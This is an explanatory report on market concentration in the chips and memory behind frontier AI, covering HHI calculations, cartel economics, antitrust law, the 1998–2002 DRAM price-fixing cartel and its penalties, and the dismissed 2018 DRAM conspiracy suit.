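# Market concentration and collusion in the memory and chip supply behind frontier AI

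## Who makes the hardware behind frontier AI, and what counts as collusion

Frontier AI models, the most capable ones available, train and run on accelerators, which are chips specialised for AI calculations. Developers install them by the thousand in data centres. Very few companies can make an accelerator or its main parts. Nvidia, an American company, sells most of the world's supply. It owns no chip factories and relies on TSMC of Taiwan, which does most of the advanced manufacturing and assembly. TSMC relies on ASML of the Netherlands, the only maker of the machines that print the finest patterns on a chip. Three firms, SK hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States, make nearly all of the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) that keeps an accelerator supplied with data.

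HBM is a form of dynamic random-access memory (DRAM), the fast working memory of computers, phones and servers. DRAM makers have repeatedly faced antitrust cases. Several pleaded guilty in the 2000s to fixing prices in the United States. Buyers later sued Samsung, SK hynix and Micron over a second alleged conspiracy, and lost in 2022. A third suit against the same three companies survived a motion to dismiss in November 2026, so it can proceed, but no court has decided whether the accusation is true.

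Because there are so few suppliers, their decisions about output and customers help determine who can build a frontier model. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) counts this concentration among the reasons governments could oversee AI through its hardware.

### One accelerator, from design software to data centre

Engineers at Nvidia, Google or another designer first describe in code what an accelerator's circuit should do. Design software turns that code into a layout of billions of transistors, then checks that signals will arrive on time and that a factory can print the result. Three firms lead the market for this software: Synopsys and Cadence, both American, and Siemens EDA, which belongs to the German group Siemens. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, measured concentration along the whole AI supply chain and put the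 combined share of the top three design software firms at 74%.

The design then goes to a factory, which builds the chip up in layers on a wafer, a thin polished disc of silicon. For each layer, a lithography machine projects a pattern of light onto a light-sensitive coating, and chemicals then etch that pattern into the material beneath. Light with a shorter wavelength can print finer lines. The finest lines need extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) light, which has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, and only ASML sells machines that print with it.

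Lithography is one step in a cycle. The factory deposits a material, prints a pattern, etches and cleans, and repeats this dozens of times until the wafer carries finished logic dies, the pieces of silicon that do the calculating. Five firms hold about 70% of the overall market for wafer-fabrication equipment, so these tools are less of a bottleneck than EUV machines. The ability to run them all at the leading edge with few enough defects to make a profit is much scarcer. Akimitsu puts Taiwan's share of leading-edge logic manufacturing at 92%, which in practice means TSMC.

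A logic die can calculate far faster than ordinary memory can deliver numbers to it. HBM addresses this by stacking DRAM dies and running connections vertically through them, which gives data a much wider path than a conventional memory module does. A "base die" at the bottom links the stack to the processor. Samsung makes the base die for HBM4, the newest generation in volume production, on its own 4-nanometre line, according to 박 (2026), in *삼성전자, 2Q HBM 점유율 21%→33% '껑충'*, a report for the Korean news site iNews24. It can do this because it makes logic chips under contract as well as memory. Samsung's HBM4 moves data at 11.7 gigabits per second, compared with at most 9.6 for the previous generation.

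Advanced packaging joins the logic die to the HBM. In TSMC's process, called CoWoS, the logic die and several HBM stacks sit side by side on a thin base layer with far denser wiring than a circuit board. Akimitsu puts TSMC's share of this kind of packaging at about 90%. Packaging needs every component at once, so a shortage of either HBM or packaging capacity delays finished accelerators even when logic dies are plentiful.

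The last step in the supply chain is getting chips into data centres. In *Business*, the chapter of its annual filing that describes its operations, Nvidia says customers typically receive whole racks, subsystems or modules, along with software. One Blackwell system connects 72 GPUs (graphics processing units, Nvidia's type of accelerator) and 36 general-purpose processors in a single liquid-cooled design. Some direct buyers are server makers and distributors, which build and resell the systems. The eventual users include cloud providers and AI developers. Many developers rent computing time from a cloud company and never own the chips.

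### Measuring concentration

Economists and regulators usually summarise a market's structure with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI). Take each firm's market share in percent, square it, and add up the squares:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

A monopoly scores 100², or 10,000, and a market of many tiny firms scores close to zero. Squaring gives large firms extra weight, so one firm with 40% adds 1,600 points, while four firms with 10% each add 400 in total. Under *Guideline 1* of the merger guidelines shared by the US Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a market above 1,800 is highly concentrated. Five equal firms would exceed that threshold with a score of 2,000, but six would score 1,667. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal firms that would produce the same score, which is often easier to picture.

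The table gives Akimitsu's figures for the chip supply chain, as they stood in July 2026.

| Step | Leading share | HHI | Age of the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud infrastructure | 63% (top three firms) | 1,410 | 2025 |
| Design software | 74% (top three firms) | 2,030 | 2025 |
| High-bandwidth memory | about 57% (top firm) | 4,174 | 2025, probably the second half |
| Advanced packaging | 90% (TSMC) | 8,100 | 2025 |
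| EUV lithography | 100% (ASML) | about 10,000 | Sole supplier, so no survey needed |
| AI accelerators | 86% (one firm) | Not given | 2025 |
| Wafer-fabrication equipment | 70% (top five firms) | Not given | 2025 |
| Silicon wafers | 90% (top five firms) | Not given | 2025 |
| Leading-edge logic manufacturing | 92% (Taiwan) | Not given | Dated 2025, but from a 2021 study |

Some of these figures are less reliable than they look. The logic figure is a country's share rather than a firm's, and its source is five years old. The packaging figure covers only CoWoS, TSMC's own process, so a broader definition of advanced packaging would give TSMC a smaller share. Accelerators have no index because Akimitsu had only the leader's share, but that share of 86% means the index would be at least 7,396 (86 squared).

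The HBM figure has gone out of date fastest. Shares of 57%, 22% and 21% produce an index of 4,174, and Wccftech's *The Tables Are Turning for Samsung in the HBM Market* reported a 22% share for Samsung in the third quarter of 2025. The Korea Herald's *Samsung narrows gap with SK hynix in HBM market in Q2* (2026) put SK hynix at 50% of revenue, Samsung at 33% and Micron at 18% in the second quarter of 2026, which gives an index of about 3,913. A year earlier, SK hynix had 64% and Samsung 15%, so the index was about 4,760 if Micron had the rest. The index fell because the gap between the same three companies narrowed, and no fourth firm has gained a visible share. With only three firms, the index cannot fall below 3,333, its value when each has a third of the market.

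DRAM as a whole, which includes HBM, has a few more suppliers. Evertiq's *DRAM revenue jumps 24.5% as cloud giants keep ordering* (2026) reports shares for the third quarter of 2026 from the research firm TrendForce: 37.8% for Samsung, 28.7% for SK hynix and 20.6% for Micron. Their contribution to the index is

37.8² + 28.7² + 20.6² = 1,428.8 + 823.7 + 424.4 ≈ 2,677

That already far exceeds 1,800, before counting anyone else. CXMT, a Chinese company and the largest of the others, took 9% of DRAM revenue that quarter, up from 5% a year earlier, according to a different research firm's estimate reported in 박 (2026), *中 CXMT, 3분기 D램 점유율 9%…1년 만에 두 배 가까이 성장*. Squaring its share adds 81 points. Nanya of Taiwan, with about 2% of revenue, adds roughly five, and the rest add almost nothing. The total is around 2,760, which is as concentrated as a market of 3.6 equal-sized firms.

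US agencies use the 1,800 threshold to judge mergers, and it is not illegal for a market to exceed it. They presume a merger unlawful if it leaves the market above 1,800 and raises the index by more than 100 points, though the merging firms can try to rebut the presumption. The increase equals twice the product of the two firms' shares, so if SK hynix bought Micron, the DRAM index would rise by 2 × 28.7 × 20.6, or about 1,180 points. The agencies used 1,800 from 1982, raised the threshold to 2,500 in 2010 and returned it to 1,800 in 2023. Design software, at 2,030, therefore counts as highly concentrated today but would not have in 2015. Brown (2026) reported in *US FTC leaning on merger guidelines to assess AI deals* that the FTC was still relying on the 2023 guidelines for AI deals in January 2026.

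A high concentration index is also weak evidence of harm. Akimitsu cites the economist Carl Shapiro's warning that concentration can rise because efficient firms win customers, and that distinguishing this from weakening competition requires studying the particular market closely. Akimitsu replies that a step such as EUV lithography has no ready substitute, so its score reflects a real bottleneck. This addresses the concern about where to draw the market's boundary, but it does not show how firms in that market behave.

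How much a bottleneck can cost buyers also depends on the input's share of the final product's cost. If memory makes up a share θ of the cost of a computing system, a 1% rise in the price of memory raises the system's cost by about θ percent. Akimitsu uses this to argue that for minerals such as gallium, which are a negligible part of a chip's cost, the danger is losing supply altogether, because even a steep price rise hardly matters. By contrast, TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) estimates that DRAM and flash storage together will take 47% of big cloud companies' capital spending in 2026 and 68% in 2027. On the 2026 figure, a further 10% rise in memory prices would add nearly 5% to the cost of the same equipment, which gives buyers a reason to contest memory prices and suppliers a reason to fix them.

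### Why cartels are tempting and unstable

A cartel is a group of competitors that agree to fix prices, limit output or divide customers. A small example shows why firms form cartels and why they cheat on them.

Suppose three identical firms make the same product at a cost of 10 per unit, and each chooses how much to make. The price is P = 100 − Q, where Q is their total output. If a firm makes q units and its two rivals together make R, it earns a profit of (90 − R − q) × q, which is highest when q = (90 − R)/2. When all three firms choose output this way, each makes 22.5 units. Total output is 67.5, the price is 32.50, and each firm earns 22.5 × 22.5 = 506.25.

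Now suppose they act together as a monopolist would. They maximise their joint profit by making 45 units, which sell at 55 each. Each firm makes 15 units and earns a profit of 45 on each, or 675 in total. Buyers get a third fewer units and pay 69% more for each one.

The arrangement is weak because each firm can earn even more by breaking its promise. If the other two stick to 15 units each, the third firm's best choice is to make (90 − 30)/2 = 30 units. The price drops to 40, and the third firm earns 30 × 30 = 900.

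| | Output per firm | Price | Profit per firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three compete | 22.5 | 32.50 | 506.25 |
| All three collude | 15 | 55.00 | 675 |
| One cheats | 30 for the cheat, 15 for each rival | 40.00 | 900 for the cheat, 450 for each rival |

If the firms met only once, each would cheat and the cartel would never start. But memory makers meet in the market quarter after quarter, and rivals can punish a cheat by going back to competition. Let δ be the weight that a firm puts on profit one period ahead, compared with the same profit today. A firm that colludes for good earns 675 in every period, worth 675/(1 − δ) in total. A firm that cheats earns 900 once and 506.25 in every period afterwards, worth 900 + 506.25δ/(1 − δ). Colluding pays at least as well when

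δ ≥ (900 − 675)/(900 − 506.25) = 225/393.75 ≈ 0.571

So the cartel holds only if firms value next period's profit at 57% or more of today's. That threshold is 52.9% for two firms and 67.1% for six, because each member of a larger cartel gets a smaller share of the profit and has more to gain by cheating. Collusion is therefore easier to sustain with fewer firms, which is the main reason authorities watch concentrated markets for collusion as well as for mergers.

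Taken literally, the 0.571 threshold is easy to meet, since a firm that discounts the future at 10% a year puts a weight of 0.91 on profit a year away. Real cartels still collapse, because the example leaves out much of what makes them hard to run. Sellers can hide discounts in private contracts, so cheating may not be seen at once. When demand falls, a firm that loses sales cannot easily tell whether a rival has undercut it or customers have stopped buying. New competitors can also take sales from a cartel, and CXMT has nearly doubled its share of DRAM revenue in a year. The example also assumes that every firm can expand at will, but a firm with full factories can neither cheat nor punish much. Finally, the law gives cartel members a reason to confess by offering immunity to the first one that does.

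Unequal firms must also agree on how to share the cartel's profit. In the example, each firm earns 506.25 by competing, a quarter of the cartel's total profit of 2,025, so a member offered less than a quarter would rather compete. If the cartel split profits by current share of DRAM revenue, Micron would fall short of that, with 20.6%. Real firms differ in their costs and products, so the example can't predict what Micron would do, but it shows why cartel members so often quarrel over quotas.

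HBM market shares have also swung sharply in recent quarters, which is some evidence against an agreement to divide customers, since such an agreement would tend to freeze shares. The investment bank Bernstein estimated from export statistics that Samsung overtook SK hynix in the third quarter of 2026, with HBM revenue of $8.7 billion against $7.6 billion, as 권 (2026) reported in *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석*. The two companies appear to be competing for Nvidia's orders. This is much weaker evidence about conventional DRAM (everything other than HBM), where the same companies could in principle restrain output while competing in HBM.

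### Agreement, parallel conduct and the law

In the example, three patient firms that each understand the arithmetic could all settle at 15 units without communicating, just by watching one another. Buyers would pay 55, the same price as if the executives had met and agreed. Economists can describe both situations with the same equations, but the law treats them very differently.

In the United States, the central rule is Section 1 of the Sherman Act, which Chambers' *Merger Control 2026* (2026), a guide for practitioners, summarises as a ban on agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. An agreement here means a shared commitment to a course of action. It need not be written or even spoken, and courts can infer it from circumstances. If competitors agree to fix prices, they cannot defend the agreement by arguing that the price was reasonable, and their executives can go to prison.

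There is no offence under Section 1 without an agreement. Charging a high price is lawful, and so is conscious parallelism, in which rivals make similar moves because each anticipates the others. In the example, even the competitive price of 32.50 is more than three times the unit cost, so a wide margin in a three-firm market does not show whether the firms colluded.

Scholars have long disagreed about whether the law should treat firms that keep prices high without an explicit agreement as colluding. Donald Turner, a law professor who later headed the Justice Department's antitrust division, argued in the 1960s that a court could not sensibly order a firm to ignore its rivals when setting prices. He thought the only effective remedy would be for judges to regulate prices or break companies up. Richard Posner, later a federal judge, replied that firms which restrain output in the expectation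 that others will do the same have in effect accepted an offer, and that buyers suffer the same harm as they would under an explicit agreement. Turner's view broadly prevailed. US law tolerates some harm to buyers in concentrated markets because judges doubt they could remove it.

Conspirators rarely leave a signed document, so plaintiffs usually start with parallel conduct and add other facts that suggest an agreement, which lawyers call plus factors. Typical examples are private exchanges of pricing plans, an abrupt and simultaneous change of strategy, or conduct that would hurt a firm if it acted alone. Since the Supreme Court's 2007 decision in *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly*, a complaint that describes only parallel conduct fails before the plaintiffs can demand internal documents from the companies.

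It is hard to tell whether a firm is acting against its own interest. A firm that stays at 15 units while its rivals do the same gives up 225 in profit this period, and a plaintiff will argue that only an agreement could explain this. The firm will answer that expanding would provoke its rivals and cost it more later. If the discount factor δ is above 0.571, holding back is in the firm's interest whether or not there is a secret deal. Evidence of communication between competitors therefore tends to carry more weight than evidence of their output.

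Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union also forbids agreements that restrict competition. It extends to "concerted practices", in which firms stop short of an agreement but knowingly replace the risks of competition with cooperation, for instance by telling one another what they plan to charge. A firm may still observe its rivals and adapt to them. The main practical difference is that European authorities can more readily punish exchanges of information.

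American companies now have less official guidance on such exchanges. At the end of the Biden administration, the US agencies withdrew their 2000 guidelines on collaboration among competitors, though this did not change the Sherman Act itself. In February 2026 they opened a public inquiry into replacement guidelines, with information sharing and algorithmic pricing among the topics, according to Arnold & Porter's *Antitrust Agency Insights* (2026).

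### Dominance by a single firm

Collusion takes at least two firms, but a single firm can be dominant, meaning that it can set prices or terms without much regard for its competitors or customers. Different rules apply to dominance. Section 2 of the Sherman Act covers monopolisation, and Article 102 of the EU treaty covers abuse of a dominant position. Neither makes dominance itself unlawful, so a company that wins its market with a better product may keep it. A dominant company breaks the law through its conduct, for example by binding customers or suppliers to itself so that rivals cannot grow. A lawful monopolist in the United States may charge what it likes, but Article 102 also forbids a dominant firm to impose unfair prices, although the European Commission has seldom brought such cases.

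Most steps in the table raise questions of dominance rather than collusion, if they raise either. ASML, for example, has no rival in EUV lithography to collude with. Memory is the clearest setting for collusion because three large firms sell similar products to the same customers. SK hynix's 50% share of HBM in the second quarter of 2026 also meets the level at which EU courts generally presume dominance, but it had fallen by 14 points in a year, so it is poor evidence that the company could ignore competitors.

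A chain of dominant firms can hurt buyers even if every firm in it acts alone. Suppose demand is the same as before, a single supplier makes a component at a unit cost of 10, and a single manufacturer turns each component into one finished product at no further cost. If one company owned both steps, it would charge 55. As separate companies, the supplier charges the manufacturer 55, the manufacturer adds its own margin, and the final price is 77.50. Buyers are worse off than under a single monopoly, and so are the two firms together. Economists call this double marginalisation, and Akimitsu cites it as the oldest formal reason to examine each step of a supply chain separately. Long-term contracts can soften the effect when the two firms bargain over volume as well as price.

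Akimitsu concludes that antitrust cannot reach the most concentrated steps, because foreign companies or states control them, and that governments must rely on export controls and industrial policy instead. This is persuasive for gallium refining in China and for lithography, where no court can create a second ASML, but less so for memory. Samsung and SK hynix are also foreign, but they sell to American customers, and US prosecutors obtained guilty pleas from both in the 2000s (SK hynix was then called Hynix).

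## The DRAM cartel of 1998 to 2002

Between 1998 and 2002, companies that made most of the world's DRAM secretly coordinated the prices they quoted to large computer makers. The participants included Samsung, Micron, Hynix (now SK hynix), Infineon of Germany, Nanya of Taiwan and five Japanese companies: NEC, Hitachi, Mitsubishi, Toshiba and Elpida, which began as a joint venture of NEC and Hitachi.

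US and European authorities date the start of the cartel differently. The European Commission found that it ran from 1 July 1998 to 15 June 2002. The US charges against Samsung and Hynix cover conduct from 1 April 1999, and the charge against Infineon covers conduct from 1 July 1999. All three charges end on 15 June 2002. The start dates need not match, because each authority was concerned with harm to its own market.

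### How the companies coordinated prices

A large computer maker can use competing quotes from several suppliers to bargain down the price of memory, unless the suppliers tell each other what they plan to quote. *Collusion Along the Learning Curve* (Asmat, 2016) reconstructs from court records how they shared this information. Mid-level managers told their sales representatives to contact their counterparts at rival companies when preparing quotes for major customers. Emails between the companies mention a shared spreadsheet of price targets.

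The cartel seems to have operated without a central committee. *Antitrust* (2010), the European Commission's press release on its decision, describes a network of contacts and secret information sharing, mostly between two companies at a time. US prosecutors identified six American customers that the conspiracy directly affected: Dell, Hewlett-Packard, Compaq, IBM, Apple and Gateway. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, Samsung's sales executives discussed prices for particular customers with competitors, agreed on price levels and issued quotes to match, then exchanged sales figures to check that everyone had kept to the agreement. Elpida also admitted to rigging a bid to the server maker Sun. It submitted what the department called complementary bids, which are offers a company intends to lose.

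Senior executives also took part. One who pleaded guilty ran Hynix's worldwide sales and marketing. Asmat found that top executives from two or more companies met in person to discuss production and supply cuts, though the surviving evidence seldom shows what they said. One email in the buyers' civil complaint records an agreement to raise prices to $3 a chip.

The companies cooperated for only part of the period. Asmat, drawing on work by the economist Roger Noll, divides the US period into three phases. The companies began talking because they had too much capacity, and they worked together to raise prices from the second quarter of 1999 to the first quarter of 2001. From April to November 2001, in what Asmat calls the "Kill Hynix" phase, the others cut prices to drive Hynix, which was short of money, out of the market. State-owned South Korean banks then rescued Hynix, and the companies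 went back to fixing prices until the US investigation began in June 2002.

Executives at competing firms kept talking during the price war. In September 2001, two of them discussed a report that Hynix would consider withdrawing supply if it received new funds and others also withdrew theirs. So communication between competitors does not by itself show that they are keeping prices up at the time.

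### Why the cartel was only partly effective

DRAM prices fell sharply at times during the conspiracy. In its *Plea Agreement* (2005) with the U.S. Department of Justice, Samsung admitted that the conspirators sometimes agreed only to slow the fall, with "varying levels of effectiveness". At other times they managed to raise prices. Samsung also added a lot of capacity and expanded its output in those years. Falling prices therefore do not rule out a cartel. They should be compared with the prices buyers would have paid without one, which nobody can observe.

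Asmat looked for the cartel's effect by comparing prices across generations of chip. In 1999 the 16-megabit chip was old, the 64-megabit chip was newer and the 128-megabit chip was the newest. During the cartel's first phase, the price of the 16-megabit chip rose as much as 25% above its early 1999 level, while the prices of the other two fell. The pattern reversed after the cartel ended.

Asmat explains the difference by how DRAM makers learn. A new chip has many defects, and a company's unit cost falls as it makes more chips. Estimates for DRAM suggest that this cost falls by about 20% each time cumulative output doubles. In the three-firm example above, the cheat made 30 units while each rival kept to 15. If the product were new and followed this learning rate, a unit that cost the rivals 10 in the next period would cost the cheat only 8. Cheating on a new chip therefore brings a lasting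 cost advantage on top of the extra sales. This advantage is small for an old chip because its makers have little left to learn.

To test this, Asmat compared how cartel members and outsiders changed their output during the collusive phases, using quarterly shipments by company and chip generation from 1997 to 2011. The comparison adjusts for experience, demand for PCs and the arrival of the next chip generation. On the 16-megabit chip, members' output fell by about 46% relative to outsiders'. The estimates for the two newer chips showed no clear effect.

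That 46% overstates the loss of supply, because outsiders produce more when a cartel restricts output. Asmat assumed that half of the gap came from members cutting output and half from outsiders raising it, and estimated that total output of the 16-megabit chip fell by between 3.1% and 24.6%. The estimate for the 128-megabit chip is the least reliable, because only six outsiders made it, with about 3% of the market between them, so they are a poor guide to what members would have done without a cartel.

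A second test gives some support to the idea that members cheated on the newest chip. The first companies to make a new DRAM chip usually remain its largest producers. The correlation between order of entry and later rank was 0.43 for the 128-megabit chip, compared with at least 0.65 for the neighbouring generations. A weaker correlation would be expected if some members had cheated and overtaken others. But the companies may also have been competing for market share, having never agreed to hold back on that chip. Asmat found no record of a specific instance of cheating or of a plan to punish it.

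Prices rose fastest in the last phase. By 18 February 2002, Hynix and Samsung had raised contract prices six times in three months, according to a timeline in AnandTech's *DRAM Price Fixing*. A 128-megabyte memory module reached $40 in April, and Dell's founder, Michael Dell, complained of cartel-like behaviour. Part of the increase came from rising demand. BetaNews' *Samsung Guilty of Memory Price Fixing* (2005) reports that Thomas Barnett, the Justice Department's antitrust chief, later said the conspiracy had led at least two computer companies to raise their prices and others to fit less memory.

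### How leniency works, and why Micron was never fined

The US Justice Department opened its investigation in June 2002 and served a grand jury subpoena on Micron that month. Alfred Censullo, a regional sales manager at Micron, withheld some of the subpoenaed documents and altered others, according to the department's *Samsung Agrees to Plead Guilty and to Pay $300 Million Criminal Fine* (2005). He pleaded guilty to obstruction of justice and received six months of home detention.

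Micron applied for leniency. Under the US programme, the first company to qualify escapes criminal prosecution, and employees who cooperate can share that protection. The company must stop taking part, admit what it did and help prosecutors build their case against the others. It can still apply after an investigation has begun, as long as prosecutors do not have enough evidence to convict it. Later applicants can bargain only for a smaller penalty.

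This creates a race. Suppose a company faces a $300 million fine and thinks prosecutors have a 30% chance of proving their case if nobody talks. Staying silent then costs it $90 million on average. Now suppose it sees an even chance that a rival will confess, which would make its own conviction certain. The expected cost of silence rises to

0.5 × 300 + 0.5 × 90 = $195 million

The first company to confess would pay no fine. Before an investigation, however, a company that confesses gives up its future profits from the cartel, which may be worth more than the fine it avoids. Once subpoenas arrive, it can expect little more profit from the cartel, so it has much less reason to stay silent.

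Micron admitted its role in the price-fixing and received amnesty for cooperating, according to the Connecticut Attorney General. US prosecutors never charged it. Press accounts sometimes get this wrong. Tech Monitor, for instance, listed Micron among the suppliers hit by the investigation that produced $731 million in fines. Censullo, a Micron employee, pleaded guilty to a crime other than price-fixing, which may have added to the confusion.

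Micron was also the first to inform the European Commission, in 2002, and received full immunity there. The Commission reduces later applicants' fines according to when they come forward and how useful their evidence is. Infineon received a 45% reduction, Hynix 27%, and Samsung, Elpida and NEC 18% each. Leniency did not protect Micron from civil suits, and the company paid settlements to buyers in the United States and Canada.

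### Fines, prison terms and civil settlements

The four companies that pleaded guilty in the United States agreed to fines totalling $729 million. The Justice Department's total of $731 million also includes fines on individuals.

| Company | US criminal fine | EU fine |
|---|---|---|
| Samsung | $300 million | €145.7 million |
| Hynix | $185 million | €51.5 million |
| Infineon | $160 million | €56.7 million |
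| Elpida, with NEC and Hitachi | $84 million | €41.3 million |
| Toshiba | None | €17.6 million |
| Mitsubishi | None | €16.6 million |
| Nanya | None | €1.8 million |
| Micron | None (leniency) | None (immunity) |

Under federal sentencing guidelines, the calculation of a price-fixing fine starts with a share of the affected sales, which saves the court the expense of working out the actual gain. The American Antitrust Institute (2014) explains that the guidelines assume a gain of 10% of the selling price. The guidelines double this to 20%, partly because high prices also harm people who stop buying. In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Joint Sentencing Memorandum* (2005), prosecutors and Samsung put the affected sales at $1.2 billion, so the base fine was $240 million. They then multiplied it by between 1.6 and 3.2, based on how senior the participants were and whether Samsung had accepted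 responsibility. That gave a range of $384 million to $768 million, which they cut to $300 million because Samsung was helping the investigation.

Hynix got a lower fine because it and the U.S. Department of Justice agreed that a larger one would threaten its survival. Their *Plea Agreement* (2005) put Hynix's affected sales at $839 million and let the company pay the fine over five years without interest. Computerworld's *Japanese firm pleads guilty to DRAM price fixing* reports that Elpida's own share of its $84 million fine was only $9.5 million, since the fine also covered sales that Hitachi and NEC had made before the joint venture.

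Prosecutors also charged executives. Four from Infineon served between four and six months in prison, and four from Hynix received terms of five to eight months. Three Samsung executives agreed in March 2006 to serve seven or eight months, and an Elpida executive later agreed to serve seven. Each also agreed to a $250,000 fine. By December 2006 the U.S. Department of Justice had charged 18 people, according to its *Samsung Korean Executive Agrees to Plead Guilty, Serve Jail Time* (2006).

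The European Commission reached its decision on 19 May 2010, eight years after Micron came forward. It addressed the decision to ten companies and fined nine of them a total of €331 million. *Putting the settlement procedure into practice* (Dekeyser, 2010) counts 24 separate legal entities within those ten groups. This was the Commission's first cartel settlement, a simplified procedure in which companies admit liability and receive a further 10% off their fines. The Commission can fine companies but cannot imprison executives.

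US prosecutors did not ask for restitution, because buyers were already suing and could claim up to three times their losses. Companies that bought DRAM directly from the makers settled for $326 million, according to Berman Tabacco's *DRAM Antitrust*. That included $73 million from Hynix and $67 million from Samsung, as reported in CRN's *Samsung, Hynix, Infineon Settle DRAM Price-Fixing Suit*.

In a separate case brought by 33 states, Samsung and Winbond, a smaller Taiwanese maker, agreed to pay $113 million in 2007, and the remaining defendants later settled with the states and private parties for $173 million, according to NAAG's *California v. Infineon Technologies* (2020). Canadian buyers recovered over $79 million, according to The Litigator's *DRAM class action settlements*. The software company Oracle sued Micron separately and settled on undisclosed terms.

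### Whether the penalties exceeded the gain

US criminal fines and the main civil settlements add up to about $1.34 billion:

729 + 326 + 113 + 173 = $1,341 million

The cartel's gain is much harder to measure. US law capped a fine at $10 million or twice the gain or loss prosecutors could prove, whichever was greater. Samsung's $300 million fine therefore implies a gain or loss of at least $150 million across the whole conspiracy. Prosecutors said they could prove enough to justify the fine, and Samsung waived its right to dispute this, so no court measured the overcharge.

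In the civil litigation, the direct buyers' economic expert, who had monthly data on the manufacturers' confidential costs, estimated that the cartel reduced industry output by between 0.8% and 13.6% during the collusive phases. Asmat notes that other economists put the price elasticity of demand for DRAM near −1, which means that a 1% cut in output raises the price by about 1%. If the elasticity were −1 throughout, the overcharge as a share of what buyers paid would equal the share of output withheld, or roughly 0.8% to 13.6%.

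Sales to major electronics manufacturers exceeded $5 billion a year, according to the Oregon Department of Justice's *AG Kroger Announces $173 Million Antitrust Settlement*, or about $12.5 billion over the ten quarters of collusion. The overcharge on those sales would be between $100 million and $1.7 billion, with a midpoint of $900 million. On these figures, the US penalties probably exceeded the gain from US sales, but the top of the range is higher than the penalties, and the gain may have been larger because the sales figure is a minimum.

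If the cartel raised prices only for the six computer makers in the plea agreements, the fines were well above the 10% gain that the guidelines assume. Samsung's fine was 25% of its affected sales to those customers, and Hynix's was 22%. But many other buyers sued and won settlements.

A penalty larger than the gain may still fail to deter a cartel, because companies may expect not to be caught. If they think they have a one-in-three chance of being caught, the penalty has to be three times the gain to deter them. Using the midpoint estimate of the gain, that would be $2.7 billion, about twice what the companies paid in the United States. They also paid years after making the sales. The American Antitrust Institute argues that US penalties for price-fixing in general are too low to deter it. This calculation leaves out prison, which adds to the deterrent because executives cannot pass a prison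 term on to shareholders.

### How the industry shrank to three large producers

DRAM makers began consolidating before the investigation. Hynix, then called Hyundai Electronics, bought its South Korean rival LG Semiconductor in 1999. NEC and Hitachi combined their DRAM businesses in Elpida, which took over Mitsubishi's in 2003. Toshiba left the standard DRAM business and sold its American factory to Micron in 2002.

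The next two exits followed price slumps. Qimonda, the memory business that Infineon had separated in 2006, filed for insolvency in January 2009. Elpida filed for bankruptcy in 2012, and Micron bought it the following year. Japan had led the world in DRAM when it agreed with the United States on minimum chip prices in 1986, but the sale left it without a large DRAM maker of its own. Nanya survived as a small producer. The remaining large producers were Samsung, Micron and Hynix, which became SK hynix after the SK Group took control of it in 2012.

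The convictions did little to stop this, because fines do not create new competitors. Prosecutors had reason to limit Hynix's fine, since one large enough to bankrupt the company would have removed a competitor. Genuine price competition also drove companies out. A DRAM factory costs so much to build that its owner will keep it running through a slump as long as the price covers materials and labour. Prices can then stay below the level needed to repay the original investment for years, and the companies with the highest costs or the most debt fail first.

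New companies have found it very hard to enter the DRAM market. A leading-edge DRAM factory now costs $15 billion to $20 billion and takes years to start up, according to Tom's Hardware's *Inside the history of DRAM price-fixing lawsuits*. A newcomer also starts with higher costs than companies that have already learned to make chips with few defects. CXMT, the one recent entrant to win a substantial share, has had Chinese state backing.

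Having fewer producers also makes collusion easier to sustain, as the earlier example showed. The prosecutions made it much riskier for rivals to email each other about prices, and buyers have cited the old convictions in both later suits. But three companies can track one another's output through earnings calls and market data, and can lawfully limit their own output without any agreement.

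## The 2016 to 2018 DRAM price rise and the failed conspiracy suit

In 2018, American buyers sued Samsung, SK hynix and Micron, accusing them of agreeing to hold back the supply of DRAM. The buyers had no incriminating emails like those from the earlier cartel and relied mainly on the companies' public actions and statements. The courts dismissed the case before the companies had to hand over internal documents. The rulings show how far three rivals can lawfully move in parallel, but not whether these three had a secret agreement.

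### What the buyers alleged

The plaintiffs were indirect purchasers, who had bought phones, computers and tablets containing DRAM rather than the chips themselves. Judge Jeffrey White of the federal district court in Northern California summarised their allegations in *In re: Dynamic Random Access Memory* (2020), published by FindLaw. The plaintiffs alleged that Samsung, Micron and SK hynix together controlled 96% of the world market, with Samsung holding about half and the other two about a quarter each.

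According to the complaint, the companies competed hard for market share before 2016. Samsung in particular expanded faster than demand, and the resulting oversupply cut the price of a chip from $2.50 in 2014 to $1.00 in 2016. In late 2015 Samsung tried to stop the slide by stockpiling chips, but its rivals did not join in and the attempt failed. Early the next year, Samsung allegedly leaked to an industry analyst that it intended to raise prices. In March 2016 Micron told investors that it saw no sense in cutting production before its rivals did, but that it was not focused on market share.

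Samsung cut supply a second time in the third quarter of 2016. Micron and SK hynix made cuts one quarter later, and prices began to climb. These cuts slowed the growth of supply without reducing output. The buyers alleged that the companies expanded supply by 15% to 20% while expecting demand to grow by 20% to 25%.

The complaint put the resulting price increase at 350% by the end of 2017. Asia Times, citing the research firm IC Insights, reported a rise of nearly 50% during 2017. The two estimates cover different periods and may be based on different products or averages.

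Restraint on this scale probably did not cause the whole price increase. If supply grew by 15% and demand by 25%, the widest gap in the alleged ranges, the price would rise by about 9% (1.25/1.15 = 1.087), given the price elasticity of −1 that economists have estimated for DRAM. Buyers respond less to prices in the short run, so the true effect could be much larger, but they would have to barely respond at all for this gap to raise the price by 350%. Demand may also have grown faster than the companies expected. SK hynix said at the time that newer manufacturing technology was bringing smaller productivity gains, and that shortages would last for some time despite attempts to increase supply.

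### Why the courts dismissed the suit

Judge White first dismissed the case on 3 September 2019, and the buyers amended their complaint the next month, according to Simpson Thacher (2022), the law firm that represented Micron. The original complaint had two main defects. The buyers had not shown that an overcharge on memory raised the price they paid for a phone or computer, and they had not given enough reason to suspect an agreement.

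The plaintiffs fixed the first defect by limiting the case to six devices and alleging that DRAM made up 5% to 25% of the cost of a device's components. White accepted that device makers would probably have passed on an increase in such a large cost. He still found no plausible conspiracy, and in November 2020 he dismissed the federal claims for good. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, upheld his decision on 7 March 2022.

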